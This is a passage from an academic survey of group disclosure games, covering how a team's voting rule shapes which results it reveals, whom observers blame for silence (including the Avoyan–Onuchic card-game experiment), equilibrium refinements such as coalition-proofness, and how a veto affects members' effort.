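Onuchic and Ramos print this limit as $k\le n/2$. The two limits agree for teams of even size, but for odd sizes their definition also lets full disclosure pass under a bare majority, such as two of three. A committee of five then has these possibilities:

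| Votes needed to disclose | Members needed to block | Equilibria that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Full disclosure only |
| 2 | 4 | Full disclosure and concealment |
| 3 | 3 | Full disclosure and concealment |
| 4 | 2 | Concealment only |
| 5 | 1 | Concealment only |

The majority case shows how lenient the test is. Suppose A, B and C each have a 0 or a 1 and need two votes to disclose. If C always recommends disclosure, while A and B refuse whenever they have a 0, silence means that A and B both have 0s. The observer's beliefs about A, B and C are then 0, 0 and 1/2, so A and B cannot do worse by disclosing, and they form a majority. Full disclosure passes the test, but only because the observer attributes silence to A and B alone, even though the three members are interchangeable.

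Onuchic and Ramos don't require the observer to judge interchangeable members alike when the team is silent. If they did, full disclosure could be supported only when any member could release the evidence alone. Under a rule that needs two or more votes, the team can stay silent without every member refusing, so the observer can't assume the worst of them all. An observer who judges them alike must then think better than the worst of each one. Every member therefore blocks disclosure of their own worst value, and the team conceals outcomes in which only one member has done well.

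### Slips, and experts who speak separately

Onuchic and Ramos (2025), in *Disclosure by Groups*, report that the sequential equilibria of a group disclosure game typically do not involve full disclosure. Sequential equilibrium, another concept from Kreps and Wilson, requires beliefs about unexpected events to make sense if those events resulted from mistakes. The analyst supposes that every player occasionally makes each possible choice by mistake, calculates the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then lets the chance of a mistake shrink towards zero.

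The consensus example shows how slips can undermine full disclosure. If each member's chance of slipping depends only on their own value, the observer's beliefs after silence add up to at least 1/2, however rare the slips are. The observer therefore values at least one silent member above 0, and that member would rather block a 0 than disclose it. But if members were far more likely to slip at (0, 0) than at any other outcome, the observer would again infer two 0s from silence, and full disclosure would survive. As with consistency, the result depends on whether members can respond to each other's values.

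Full disclosure can also depend on people believing that their own choice makes no difference. Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, study several experts who know the same facts and advise a decision maker who benefits from learning more of them. When the experts disclose simultaneously, the game typically has several equilibria. In that case, the equilibrium the decision maker likes best does not survive iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. This procedure removes every strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better, then repeats the step in the smaller game that remains.

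Suppose two experts know a fact that both would prefer to hide, and either can reveal it. If each expects the other to reveal it, neither gains by keeping quiet, so both revealing it is an equilibrium. But keeping quiet is never worse for either expert, and it is better if the other also keeps quiet. The deletion test therefore removes the equilibrium in which both speak. The team model already excludes this kind of equilibrium, because its members make recommendations as if their own vote decided the result.

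### An incumbent who would rather say nothing

Gieczewski and Titova object to a different weakness, which can appear even when one person controls all the evidence. In their example, a centrist incumbent learns whether the state of the world favours a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. The two states are equally likely. The incumbent can prove the state to a voter or say nothing, and cares only about being re-elected. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the challenger the state favours, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent.

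In one equilibrium, the incumbent says nothing in either state, so the voter learns nothing. Either challenger is then worth 0.5 on average, and the voter keeps the incumbent. In another equilibrium, the incumbent always reveals the state and always loses. This works if silence would lead the voter to believe that one state, say the right-wing one, is at least 90% likely. A silent incumbent would then lose to the right-wing challenger, so the incumbent is no worse off speaking. The voter prefers this equilibrium because it yields 1 instead of 0.9.

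A version of the consistency test would not rule it out. The voter's belief would be correct if only incumbents who had seen the right-wing state kept quiet, so a possible plan could produce it. Gieczewski and Titova already require every belief to be feasible in this sense. They find it implausible that the voter reads silence as a sign of one state when the incumbent has the same reason to be silent in both. The committee of three needs a similarly lopsided belief to support full disclosure.

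The incumbent could tell the voter that silence is in the incumbent's interest whatever the state, so the voter should keep their prior if they hear nothing. If the voter accepts this, the incumbent gains in both states, which makes the announcement believable. Only the equilibrium in which the incumbent always stays silent survives.

### Coalitions of possible senders

The incumbent who has seen the left-wing state and the one who has seen the right-wing state are two types of the same sender. Only one type exists in any actual election, so the types can't make a pact as team members can. A coalition of types is a group of types for whom the same announcement would be both true and profitable.

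An equilibrium gives each type a payoff. An announcement that offers a group of types a new payoff $\widetilde w$ upsets the equilibrium under three conditions:

1. Every type in the group currently gets less than $\widetilde w$.
2. No type outside the group that also gets less than $\widetilde w$ can produce the evidence that the group would send.
3. Every message the group would send earns $\widetilde w$ when the observer correctly infers who is sending it.

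Types that already get $\widetilde w$ or more have no reason to imitate the group. Gieczewski and Titova call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no announcement meets these conditions. They call the group that makes a successful announcement a blocking coalition, although the group only gives the observer a reason to abandon the old equilibrium and can't block a release.

They also give a procedure for finding every such equilibrium, which they call the greedy partition algorithm. At each step, the analyst looks for a group of the remaining types that can produce evidence no other remaining type can, and can earn the same payoff from every message it sends. The analyst picks the group with the highest payoff within certain limits, removes it, and continues until no types remain. If $W_t$ is the set of payoffs available to such groups at step $t$, and $R_t$ is the set of remaining types, the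 group chosen gets

$$w_t=\max\Big(W_t\cap\big[\max_{\theta\in R_t}\underline u(\theta),\;w_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

The upper limit is the previous group's payoff. The lower limit uses $\underline u(\theta)$, the payoff that type $\theta$ can secure even if the observer reads every message as unfavourably as the evidence permits. If no payoff lies within the limits, the run ends without an equilibrium.

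The inventor with an even chance of having an untested prototype provides an example. Tested prototypes are worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, and an untested one is worth 1.5 on average. The algorithm takes three steps:

1. An inventor with a 3 can prove it, and nobody else can send that proof. The payoff is 3.
2. Among the remaining types, an inventor with a 2 can get the most, again by proving it.
3. An inventor with a 1 could get 1 by proving it. But if this inventor stays silent along with those who have a 0 or no evidence, the observer values all of them at 1.17. This is higher, so the last group contains everyone who remains.

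This is the equilibrium found earlier for Dye's model. If the inventor always has evidence, the algorithm removes 3, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, which gives full disclosure. The test therefore supports unravelling for a lone sender of this kind, but supports silence for the incumbent.

The algorithm works because any better offer it missed would be a credible announcement. Suppose a new group of remaining types could get more than the group just chosen, but no more than the group chosen before that. All the remaining types would want to join or imitate the new group, but by construction those outside it cannot produce its evidence. The types already removed would gain nothing by imitating it, since they get at least as much as the offer.

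### Types that leave others behind

The test doesn't simply choose the equilibrium that is best for the sender on average. In another example from Gieczewski and Titova, a sender is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and independently has a feature A or B that has nothing to do with quality. The sender can reveal either fact, both or neither. The payoff is

$$\sqrt{P(\text{high})}-8\left(P(A)-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

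where the probabilities are the receiver's beliefs. High types want to reveal their quality, but every type loses if the receiver learns about the feature.

| What the sender reveals | High types | Low types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Quality only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everything | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Someone who did not yet know their type would choose to reveal nothing. But a high type can get 1 by proving high quality without revealing the feature, which leaves the low types with 0. The middle row is therefore the coalition-proof result. Revealing everything is also an equilibrium, but only if the receiver reads any vaguer message as a sign of one particular feature.

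### When no equilibrium survives

A coalition-proof equilibrium always exists when the sender has two possible types, but may not exist when there are three. In the counterexample from Gieczewski and Titova, the three types are equally likely. Type 1 can send message a or b, type 2 can send only a, and type 3 can send only b. The sender gets 0 from message a if only type 2 sends it, rising to 0.5 if type 1 always sends it too. The sender gets 0.9 from message b if only type 3 sends it, falling to 0.4 if type 1 always sends it too.

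In the only equilibrium, type 1 sends b, so types 1 and 3 get 0.4 and type 2 gets 0. Types 1 and 2 could announce that they will both send a, which would give each of them 0.5. But that isn't an equilibrium, because type 3 would then get 0.9 from b and type 1 would want to switch back to b. Type 1 can't mix the two messages either, because to get the same payoff from both, it would have to send a at least two thirds of the time and also at most one third of the time.

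One could fairly object that this announcement should not count. Once the receiver believes it, type 1 prefers b to a, so type 1 would not keep to it. The test does not detect this because it compares the new payoff only with what each type got in the old equilibrium. Coalition-proofness among players, by contrast, counts a joint deviation only if no smaller group of the deviators would abandon it.

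Gieczewski and Titova give several conditions that guarantee existence. One of them, betweenness, requires that when the observer can't tell two groups of types apart, the payoff lies between what the groups would get if the observer could. Betweenness holds whenever the payoff is the observer's average estimate, as it is for the inventor, and existence then doesn't depend on what evidence is available.

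Betweenness is not needed if either of two other conditions holds. The first is that for any two messages the sender has a third that means "one or the other", and every message has at least as many equivalent versions as there are types. The second is that any group can accept a lower payoff without changing its membership. Then, if the next group's payoff would exceed the previous group's, the algorithm can lower it to the previous group's level and continue.

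### The link to truth-leaning equilibria

Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry reached some of the same predictions in 2017 by giving honesty a tiny advantage. In their evidence games, a sender can reveal everything or pass for certain other types, as an inventor with a 0 can pass for one with no evidence. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, a sender who can do no better by hiding something tells the whole truth, and the observer takes any unexpected message at face value. An unexpected proof that the prototype is worth 1 would therefore earn the inventor 1, less than the 1.17 from silence, so the inventor still keeps quiet.

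Under their conditions, these equilibria give the observer the same result as committing in advance to a reward for each message. Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium of an evidence game is also coalition-proof. If no two groups of types would earn the same payoff by pooling, each type gets the same payoff under both concepts.

The proof relies on betweenness, which evidence games satisfy and which implies that a mixture of types can't earn more than its best part. Suppose some group could announce a plan that gave all its members more than they got in the old equilibrium. The members who told the truth in that equilibrium got less than the new payoff, and so did anyone imitating them, all of whom also belong to the group. The remaining members hid the truth because they would have got even less by revealing it. The group is a mixture of these parts, so under betweenness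 it can't earn the new payoff.

The incumbent's payoff doesn't satisfy betweenness. The incumbent loses if the voter knows the state and wins if the voter can't tell which state it is, so the incumbent's payoff is higher when the states are mixed than when either is known. This is why the voter's favourite equilibrium fails the test in that example, while the observer's favourite passes in evidence games.

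### Earlier tests based on announcements

Joseph Farrell proposed neologism-proofness in 1993 for games in which talk is free and proves nothing. A sender invents a new message meaning "my type is in this group". The message is credible if exactly the types in the group would gain from being believed, and an equilibrium fails if such a message exists. Gieczewski and Titova compare this and related tests by what a deviating group may send:

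| Test | Messages the group may send |
|---|---|
| Neologism-proofness, and a similar test that Grossman and Perry proposed in 1986 | One unused message |
| Announcement-proofness (1991) | Several unused messages |
| Undefeated equilibrium (1993) | Unused messages that belong to another equilibrium |
| Coalition-proofness over types | Any mixture of messages, including ones already in use |

The last row matters if silence already occurs. Suppose the incumbent always keeps quiet in the right-wing state but reveals the left-wing state nine times in ten. The right-wing state is then about 91% likely after silence, so the incumbent always loses and has no reason to change. Because silence is already in use, a test limited to unused messages doesn't cover an announcement that gives it a new meaning. Gieczewski and Titova allow this announcement, and it removes the equilibrium.

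Allowing fewer announcements has the advantage that more equilibria survive. In the three-type example, the announcement by types 1 and 2 doesn't belong to any equilibrium, so the game's only equilibrium is undefeated.

### Where the tests disagree

The consistency test takes the disclosure rule as given and checks whether silence could mean what the observer thinks it means. It doesn't check whether anyone would want to follow the plans that give silence that meaning. Gieczewski and Titova take the sender's interests as given and look for announcements that would serve them. Their test requires a single sender who controls the evidence and whose payoff depends only on what the observer believes. The incumbent's full revelation passes a consistency test but fails theirs.

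A consensus team can give the opposite result. Suppose we treat the two members, each with a value of 0 or 1, as a single sender whose four types are the four possible outcomes, and count an announcement only if both members gain. Starting from full disclosure, both could gain from silence only at (0, 0). But an observer who knew this would assign each member a value of 0 after silence, so neither would gain. Full disclosure therefore passes this version of the announcement test, although it fails the consistency test.

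Treating the team as one sender hides the conflict between its members. At (0, 1), member 1 wants silence and member 2 wants disclosure, and the consensus rule lets member 1 block it. If the members could make separate announcements, each could say "I will block whenever I have a 0". The observer would then value each silent member at 1/3, so every member with a 0 would gain, and members with a 1 would not want to join in. These announcements would upset full disclosure. If only member 1 made the announcement, however, the observer would infer from silence that member 1 had a 0. Member 1 would then gain nothing, because a member with a bad result benefits from blocking only if the observer thinks the colleague might have blocked instead.

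## Whom silence is held against: theory and laboratory evidence

When a team discloses nothing, the harm to each member's reputation depends on whom the observer suspects of blocking the release. In theory, the observer should think worse of members who were better able to secure disclosure. Avoyan and Onuchic, in *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, tested this prediction in a laboratory. The people who judged silent groups did take members' power to secure disclosure into account, but much less than the theory predicts.

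### Blame as a fall in the observer's belief

Onuchic and Ramos measure blame by the no-disclosure belief. A member's blame increases if a change in the disclosure rule lowers the observer's belief about that member when nothing is disclosed. Blame in this sense doesn't imply wrongdoing, because the observer cannot see who refused to disclose, and a member who wanted to release the evidence can be blamed for a colleague's refusal.

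The total blame a team bears for silence depends on the disclosure rule. In the example of two members who each have a 0 or a 1, silence lowers the observer's beliefs from 1/2 each to (0, 0) under the unilateral rule, a total fall of 1; to (0, 1/2) when member 1 leads, a total fall of 1/2; and to (1/3, 1/3) under consensus, a total fall of 1/3.

The total can vary because the observer's estimates have to be right on average for each member separately. A harsh judgement of a member after silence has to balance that member's good results after disclosure, not a kinder judgement of a colleague. Onuchic and Ramos therefore do not divide a member's blame by the team's total.

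### How a change in the rule moves blame

Proposition 1 of the December 2023 version describes how a slight change in the rule affects blame in equilibria where no member is ever indifferent between disclosure and silence. A small enough change leaves everyone's recommendations the same, so beliefs change only because the team conceals a different mix of outcomes.

If the members of a set $I$ recommend disclosure and the others do not, the chance of silence is $1-D(I)$. When the rule raises $D(I)$ by a small amount $dD(I)$, the chance of silence shrinks by the proportion

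$$r(I)=\frac{dD(I)}{1-D(I)}.$$

The proposition compares this proportion for sets that include member $i$ with the proportion for sets that do not:

$$\min_{I\ni i} r(I)\;\ge\;\max_{I\not\ni i} r(I)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\omega_i^{ND}\le 0.$$

In words, member $i$'s blame cannot fall if the change reduces silence at least as sharply when $i$ recommends disclosure as when $i$ does not. The minimum excludes the whole team because a team that unanimously recommends disclosure never stays silent. The maximum includes the empty set, for which $r$ is zero. If the inequality holds after swapping the sets that contain $i$ with those that do not, member $i$'s blame cannot rise.

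The proof uses the fact that member $i$'s threshold for recommending disclosure, the no-disclosure belief, is also the average of $\omega_i$ over the outcomes the team conceals. Among those outcomes, the amounts by which $\omega_i$ exceeds the belief therefore balance the amounts by which it falls short. If the new rule discloses a larger share of the outcomes above the belief than of those below it, the average of $\omega_i$ over the outcomes still concealed must fall. The proof doesn't require the members' values to be independent.

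Onuchic and Ramos draw two corollaries. A rule becomes more unilateral if $r(I)$ is the same positive number for every set except the empty set and the whole team. When this happens, no member's blame falls. A member becomes more pivotal if the chance of disclosure rises only for sets that include that member and falls only for sets that do not. When this happens, that member's blame does not fall.

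The two members with a 0 or a 1 illustrate both results. Settling disagreements by a coin toss instead of requiring consensus makes the rule more unilateral and lowers both beliefs from 1/3 to 1/4. If the team tosses the coin only when member 1 wants disclosure and member 2 does not, and otherwise requires consensus, the belief about member 1 falls to 1/5 and the belief about member 2 rises to 2/5. The team now discloses member 1's good results half the time when member 2 objects, so its silence hides fewer of them.

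In a larger team, several members can become more pivotal together. Suppose three members with independent values of 0 or 1 need consensus to disclose, so that the belief about each after silence is 3/7. If members 1 and 2 gain the right to disclose without member 3, the beliefs about them fall to 1/3. The belief about member 3 rises to 1/2, because member 3 no longer affects the decision and silence is therefore uninformative about member 3's value.

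Larger changes in the rule can also change what members recommend. Avoyan and Onuchic extend the result to changes of any size for two members whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They assume that neither member's lone recommendation is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Here, the belief is about 0.38 under consensus and 1/3 when a fair coin settles disagreements. Onuchic and Ramos (2025) likewise find that receivers interpret a group's messages less favourably for members with relatively more power.

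### A card game with an evaluator

To see whether real observers reason this way, Avoyan and Onuchic recruited 224 people at Indiana University in spring 2024. They had set out their hypotheses in advance in a public registry. In most sessions, participants played in groups of three: member A, member B and an evaluator. Each round went as follows:

1. A computer drew one card from each of two decks numbered 0 to 10. Member A saw only card A, and member B saw only card B.
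2. Each member recommended reporting or not reporting the pair of cards.
3. The group's rule turned the two recommendations into a decision. The evaluator then saw both cards or neither.
4. The evaluator guessed the value of each card, to the nearest half.
5. Everyone saw the cards and the guesses.

Evaluators earned more points for more accurate guesses, and each member earned more when the evaluator guessed a higher value for that member's card. Ten points were worth a dollar. An exact guess earned the evaluator 110 points, and a guess that missed by five earned 68. A member earned 110 points from a guess of 10, 68 from a guess of 5 and almost nothing from a guess of 0.

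Avoyan and Onuchic compared four treatments, two of which used the unilateral and consensus rules. In the leader treatment, the group followed A's recommendation 99% of the time and B's 1% of the time. In the individual treatment, one sender with one card decided alone, and the evaluator made one guess.

Each participant played two practice rounds and then 30 real ones, with the same treatment and role. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour. Everyone knew the rule, and evaluators saw a reminder of it whenever a group reported nothing. Under the unilateral rule, for example, they read that both members had recommended not reporting.

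### What evaluators made of silence

If silence told evaluators nothing about a card, their best guess would be the average value, 5. Avoyan and Onuchic measure how far below this they guessed with a scepticism index:

$$\sigma_i=\frac{5-\text{guess}_i}{5}$$

An index of 0 means the evaluator treated silence as uninformative, while an index of 1 means the evaluator assumed the worst. A negative index would mean silence raised the evaluator's opinion.

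| Treatment | A: theory | A: observed | B: theory | B: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.24 | 0.243 | 0.24 | 0.249 |
| Leader | Near 1 | 0.433 | Near 0 | 0.209 |
| Unilateral | 1 | 0.335 | 1 | 0.320 |
| Individual | 1 | 0.444 | – | – |

The theoretical figures come from a model with a continuous range of values and, in the leader treatment, a vanishingly small chance that B decides. With eleven cards and a 1% chance that B decides, the predictions are about 0.27 under consensus, 0.95 for the leader and 0.03 for B. These predictions are too close to the theoretical figures to affect the comparison with what evaluators did.

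Avoyan and Onuchic had registered three predictions about the order of these numbers, and all three differences were in the predicted direction. Evaluators were more sceptical of group members under the unilateral rule than under consensus, and more sceptical of a leader than of member A under consensus, both by statistically significant margins. They were also less sceptical of the powerless member B in the leader treatment than of member B under consensus, but this difference (0.209 against 0.249) was well short of significance (p = 0.74). The predictions also imply that evaluators should be less sceptical of a leader's powerless partner than of member B under the unilateral rule, and they were, by a significant margin.

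These results support the claim that power attracts blame, at least for a leader and for members who can each disclose alone. The evidence that a lack of power protects a member from blame is weaker. A veto over the report made little difference to how evaluators judged B.

The sizes of the effects are much further from the theory than their order. Where the theory predicts unravelling, evaluators should have guessed 0 for a silent sender. They guessed 2.8 on average in the individual treatment and about 3.4 for each member under the unilateral rule. Earlier experiments with a single sender had found similar leniency. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used secret numbers with an average of 3 and a minimum of 1. In the treatment with repeated feedback, where the published 2021 version found the most unravelling, receivers guessed 1.897 on average after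 silence. Avoyan and Onuchic convert this to their own index:

$$\frac{3-1.897}{3-1}=0.552$$

Their individual treatment gave 0.444, so their evaluators were somewhat more lenient than receivers in that treatment.

Evaluators made the opposite error in the leader treatment. Silence there is almost uninformative about B's card, but they guessed that the card was about 4 instead of 5. Avoyan and Onuchic interpret this as "social blame", which falls on people simply because they belong to the group.

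They also found that responsibility seemed to weaken when members shared it. In a silent group under the unilateral rule, both members chose concealment, so each should look as bad as a silent individual. But evaluators were significantly less sceptical of these members than of the individual. Evaluators judged a leader (0.433) almost exactly as they judged an individual (0.444).

After the game, all participants said what they would guess about a silent group if they were the evaluator. They could earn a $3 bonus by correctly predicting a randomly chosen participant's behaviour. In these answers, the treatments again followed the predicted order, and the difference for B between the leader and consensus treatments was again not significant.

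| Who answered | Individual | Leader: A | Leader: B | Unilateral: A | Unilateral: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.089 | 0.361 | 0.400 |
| Senders | 0.461 | 0.438 | 0.152 | 0.450 | 0.455 |

People who had played as senders assigned about as much blame to each member under the unilateral rule as to a leader or an individual. They had made the recommendations themselves and apparently understood that both members must have chosen silence. Evaluators still gave members of a group the benefit of the doubt, but their index for the leader's partner was 0.089, less than half its value during play. Evaluators may therefore have blamed the partner during play partly out of careless habit, which they dropped when they considered the question afresh.

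All these figures come from a draft written while Avoyan and Onuchic were still collecting data. It covers four of the eight sessions per treatment planned in *Disclosure in Groups* (Avoyan and Onuchic, 2024). Each group treatment had only 20 evaluators, and each evaluator made many guesses, so tests that treat every guess as independent would overstate the precision of the results. The abstract of a later talk by Onuchic, *How do groups speak and how are they understood?* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), still reports the link between power and scepticism and the difference between groups and individuals. But it now describes observers as typically less sceptical than the theory predicts and omits the excess scepticism towards B, which makes that finding the least secure of the three.

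### Which cards members hid

In theory, members should recommend concealment below a cut-off equal to the evaluator's guess. Avoyan and Onuchic looked at each sender's last 20 rounds and counted the sender as using a cut-off if every card the sender hid was lower than every card the sender wanted to report, setting aside up to two overlaps. Between 80% and 85% of senders met this test in every treatment.

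Leaders generally had lower cut-offs than members who needed consensus. More than half of the leaders who used a cut-off hid nothing above a 4, while about half of the consensus members hid cards up to a 5. The difference was largest among people holding a 4, who were significantly more likely to recommend reporting when made leader. Leaders also had much lower cut-offs than their powerless partners, as the theory predicts.

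The comparison between the unilateral and consensus rules was inconclusive. Members under the unilateral rule had a cut-off below 4 more often than members under the consensus rule, but had one below 5 less often. They also tended to hide more than leaders did, although the theory predicts that both disclose everything.

Most senders hid more cards than was in their interest. A leader who expects a guess of 2.8 should hide only a 0, 1 or 2. Avoyan and Onuchic report that senders' cut-offs were highly correlated with the guesses they said they would make as evaluators, but a sender whose stated guess was one point higher had a cut-off only about a quarter of a point higher, whereas the theory predicts a full point. By this estimate, a sender who expected a guess of 2 still hid cards up to about 4. A single questionnaire answer is a noisy measure of what someone expected during play, which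 would itself reduce the estimated effect.

This behaviour makes the evaluators look less mistaken. If a leader hides everything up to a 4, the average hidden card is 2, so an evaluator who guesses 2.8 is off by less than one point. The same guess is almost three points too high when judged against the theory's prediction of full disclosure. Under consensus, the evaluators' guesses match the theory closely, but this is partly a coincidence. If both members hide every card up to a 5, the average hidden card is about 4.2, so evaluators who guessed 3.8 were slightly too harsh.

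### Too few steps of reasoning

Unravelling requires people to think through a chain of other people's decisions, and many may stop early. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, tested this explanation by shortening the chain. Their participants played workers in groups of six, with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Workers could pay to reveal their productivity and receive a wage equal to it, or conceal it and receive the average productivity of everyone who concealed. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone except the least productive worker reveals.

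When revealing costs 100, the best worker gets 507 by revealing. If everyone conceals, the wage is 483, so this worker should reveal without needing to predict anyone else's choice. The second-best worker would get 482 by revealing, just below 483, and so should reveal only if they expect the best worker to do so, which lowers the wage for those who conceal to about 458. The fifth-best worker has to follow five such steps. When revealing costs only 28, the three best workers gain from it even if everyone else conceals, and the next two need only foresee that those three will reveal.

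Some groups chose without seeing one another's decisions. Others watched everyone's current choice on a screen for five minutes and could change their own at any time, which removed the need to predict. The share of the five best workers who revealed was as follows:

| Cost of revealing | Choices hidden | Choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 67% |
| 28 | 78% | 95% |

None of the fifth-best workers revealed when the cost was high and choices were hidden, compared with 91% when the cost was low and choices were visible. The effect of cost was statistically significant, but the effect of visibility was only weakly significant, and at the high cost the rise from 55% to 67% with visible choices was not significant. When revealing is expensive, one worker who conceals for no good reason can stop the chain, even if everyone's choices are visible.

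This is convincing evidence that senders hide too much partly because they cannot follow the whole chain. It does not directly explain the evaluators' behavior, because a computer set the wages in this experiment, but a similar calculation suggests that evaluators stop early too. A lone sender who expects a guess of 5 hides every card below 5. An evaluator who foresees this should guess 2, which corresponds to an index of 0.6. The average index in Avoyan and Onuchic's individual treatment was 0.444, so evaluators on average fell short of even this one step.

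Other information can also make receivers less sceptical of silence. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's private information. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers made higher guesses after silence. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The result fits a model in which receivers are partly naive and infer too little from a sender's silence.

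Neither limited reasoning nor naivety explains the differences specific to groups. Under the unilateral rule, two members who expect guesses of 5 both hide every card below 5. Their cards are independent, so the average hidden card is again 2, and an evaluator who reasons one step ahead should judge each member as they would an individual. The lower scepticism towards groups must have another cause, such as greater difficulty in reasoning about two people at once. Naivety also cannot explain the harsh judgement of a leader's partner, because it pulls guesses towards 5, which is almost the right guess for B.

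### Consideration for a partner

In the later abstract, Onuchic argues that the results are consistent with social preferences, meaning that members care about one another's payoffs. This could affect the unilateral rule, because a member's recommendation to report changes the decision under that rule only if the partner has recommended concealment. A considerate member with a middling card might therefore hold it back to avoid exposing a partner who wants to hide. A leader's recommendation decides almost every case, so the leader can't draw the same inference about the partner's card.

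This would explain why members under the unilateral rule hid more than leaders, and why evaluators judged them more leniently. But consideration for a partner would not prevent unravelling by itself. If evaluators guessed correctly on average, partners who wanted to hide their cards would lose nothing on average when someone reported them. Consideration matters when evaluators are already too lenient, since reporting then takes away an undeserved benefit. Consideration also does not explain why evaluators marked B down in the leader treatment.

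Onuchic contrasts the findings with the "romance of leadership", the tendency to overestimate a leader's responsibility for a group's results. In this experiment, evaluators held leaders less responsible for silence than they should have according to the theory.

### When outsiders judge a committee's decision

Evaluators of groups are not always too lenient. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) studied how outsiders rate the ability of committee members. Some of their 282 participants formed two-member committees that chose whether to approve a risky project, and approval required both votes. Each member received a clue about whether the project would succeed. With probability two thirds, the member had high ability and the clue was always right. Otherwise, the clue was no better than a coin toss.

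Two high-ability members always receive the same clue, so conflicting clues prove that at least one member has low ability. Members who care only about the project should reject it if their clues conflict. An outsider who understands this can infer from an approval that the clues agreed, but learns less from a rejection. With these probabilities, the outsider should put each member's chance of high ability at 77% after an approval and 61% after a rejection. If members' pay also depends on their ratings, they have a reason to approve some projects despite conflicting clues. With the experiment's payments, this shrinks the predicted gap between the two ratings to 5 percentage points.

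Evaluators rated members more highly after an approval in every treatment, and the gap was smaller when members' pay depended on the ratings. But committees whose pay depended on ratings did not approve projects more often than other committees when their clues conflicted. Renes and Visser also compared the ratings with committees' actual behavior. Ratings were too low on average when evaluators saw only the decision, but close to what the evidence justified when each member also stated how confident they were in it.

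In theory, such statements are uninformative if members want high ratings, because everyone would express whatever level of confidence looks best. Yet about half of the members whose pay depended on ratings let their clues influence what they said. Evaluators gave more credit for confident statements, and their ratings were considerably more informative about ability than when they saw only the decision.

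The two members of these committees had equal votes and the same interests, so the experiment does not test whether evaluators blame the right person. It does suggest a remedy for the blame that fell on the leader's partner in the card game, where members could not speak to the evaluator. A member of a silent group could claim to have recommended disclosure. In theory the evaluator should ignore this claim, since a member with a bad card would make it too, but enough people may be honest to make it somewhat informative.

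## How the right to block disclosure changes members' effort

In the card game, a computer dealt the cards, so members had no influence over which cards they got. Members of real teams produce their own results, and how hard they work may depend on what the team will later disclose. Onuchic and Ramos therefore add a production stage before the disclosure game.

Each member $i$ chooses to work, at a cost of $c_i$, or to shirk, at no cost. The outcome is then drawn at random. Every outcome is possible whatever the members choose, but good ones are more likely when more members work. The team then decides, as before, whether to disclose the outcome.

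The observer never sees who worked, so what the observer believes when the team discloses nothing depends on the effort the observer expects. A member who secretly shirks changes the odds of a good outcome but not that belief.

### The two rewards for effort

Onuchic and Ramos ask when there is an equilibrium in which everyone works. Let $e_N$ mean that all members work, $e_{N\setminus i}$ that all except $i$ work, and $ND$ that the team discloses nothing. Member $i$ is willing to work if

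$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(\omega_i\mid e_N)-\mathbb{E}(\omega_i\mid e_{N\setminus i})}_{\text{direct benefit}}+\underbrace{P(ND\mid e_{N\setminus i})\big[\mathbb{E}(\omega_i\mid ND;e_{N\setminus i})-\mathbb{E}(\omega_i\mid ND;e_N)\big]}_{\text{misattributed blame}}\;\ge\;c_i.$$

The direct benefit is how much $i$'s work raises $i$'s own average value. Under full disclosure, this is the only reward for working.

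Misattributed blame arises because the observer wrongly assumes that a shirker worked. If the observer knew that $i$ had shirked, the estimate of $i$'s value after silence would be the first term in the square brackets. The actual estimate is the second term. If the second term is lower, the observer undervalues the shirker after silence, which gives $i$ an extra reason to work. If it is higher, the observer overvalues the shirker, and $i$ has less reason to work.

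### When effort helps only a colleague

A small example, which is not from their paper, shows how a veto can motivate people. Two members can each help the other. A member's value is 1 with probability 3/4 if the other member helps and 1/4 if not, and it is 0 otherwise. The two values are independent, and helping does not affect the helper's own value.

Under the unilateral rule, the team is silent only when both members have a 0, so each member's payoff is always their own value. Helping therefore brings the helper no benefit. If it reduces the helper's payoff by 0.2, the members face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.55 on average if both help and 0.25 if neither does, but a member who stops helping while the other continues gets 0.75, so an agreement to help each other would not be self-enforcing.

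Under consensus, suppose that each member blocks disclosure when they have a 0, and that the observer expects both to help:

1. If both help, they both have a 1 with probability 9/16, and the team discloses. It is silent with probability 7/16. A given member has a 1 that the other blocks with probability 3/16, so the no-disclosure belief is $\tfrac{3}{16}/\tfrac{7}{16}=\tfrac37$.
2. Before costs, each member's average payoff is $\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot1+\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot\tfrac37=\tfrac34$.
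3. If member 1 secretly stops helping, member 2 has a 1 only a quarter of the time, and the chance of disclosure falls to 3/16. The belief is still 3/7, so member 1's average payoff is $\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot1+\tfrac{13}{16}\cdot\tfrac37=\tfrac{15}{28}$.
4. Helping therefore pays as long as it costs no more than $\tfrac34-\tfrac{15}{28}=\tfrac{3}{14}$, or about 0.21.

The direct benefit is zero here, so the whole reward comes from misattributed blame. If member 1 shirks, nine out of thirteen silences hide a 1 that member 1 wanted to release. An observer who knew this would estimate member 1's value at 9/13, but the actual estimate is 3/7. The effort condition gives the same total:

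$$\tfrac{13}{16}\left(\tfrac{9}{13}-\tfrac37\right)=\tfrac{3}{14}$$

Under consensus, a member with a 1 can't release it if the other has a 0, so each has a reason to help the other succeed. Each member's help raises the other's average value by 1/2, so the pair gains from any help that costs less than 1/2. But consensus supports help only up to a cost of 3/14, because the helper's reward is smaller than the benefit.

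### Which rule rewards which effort

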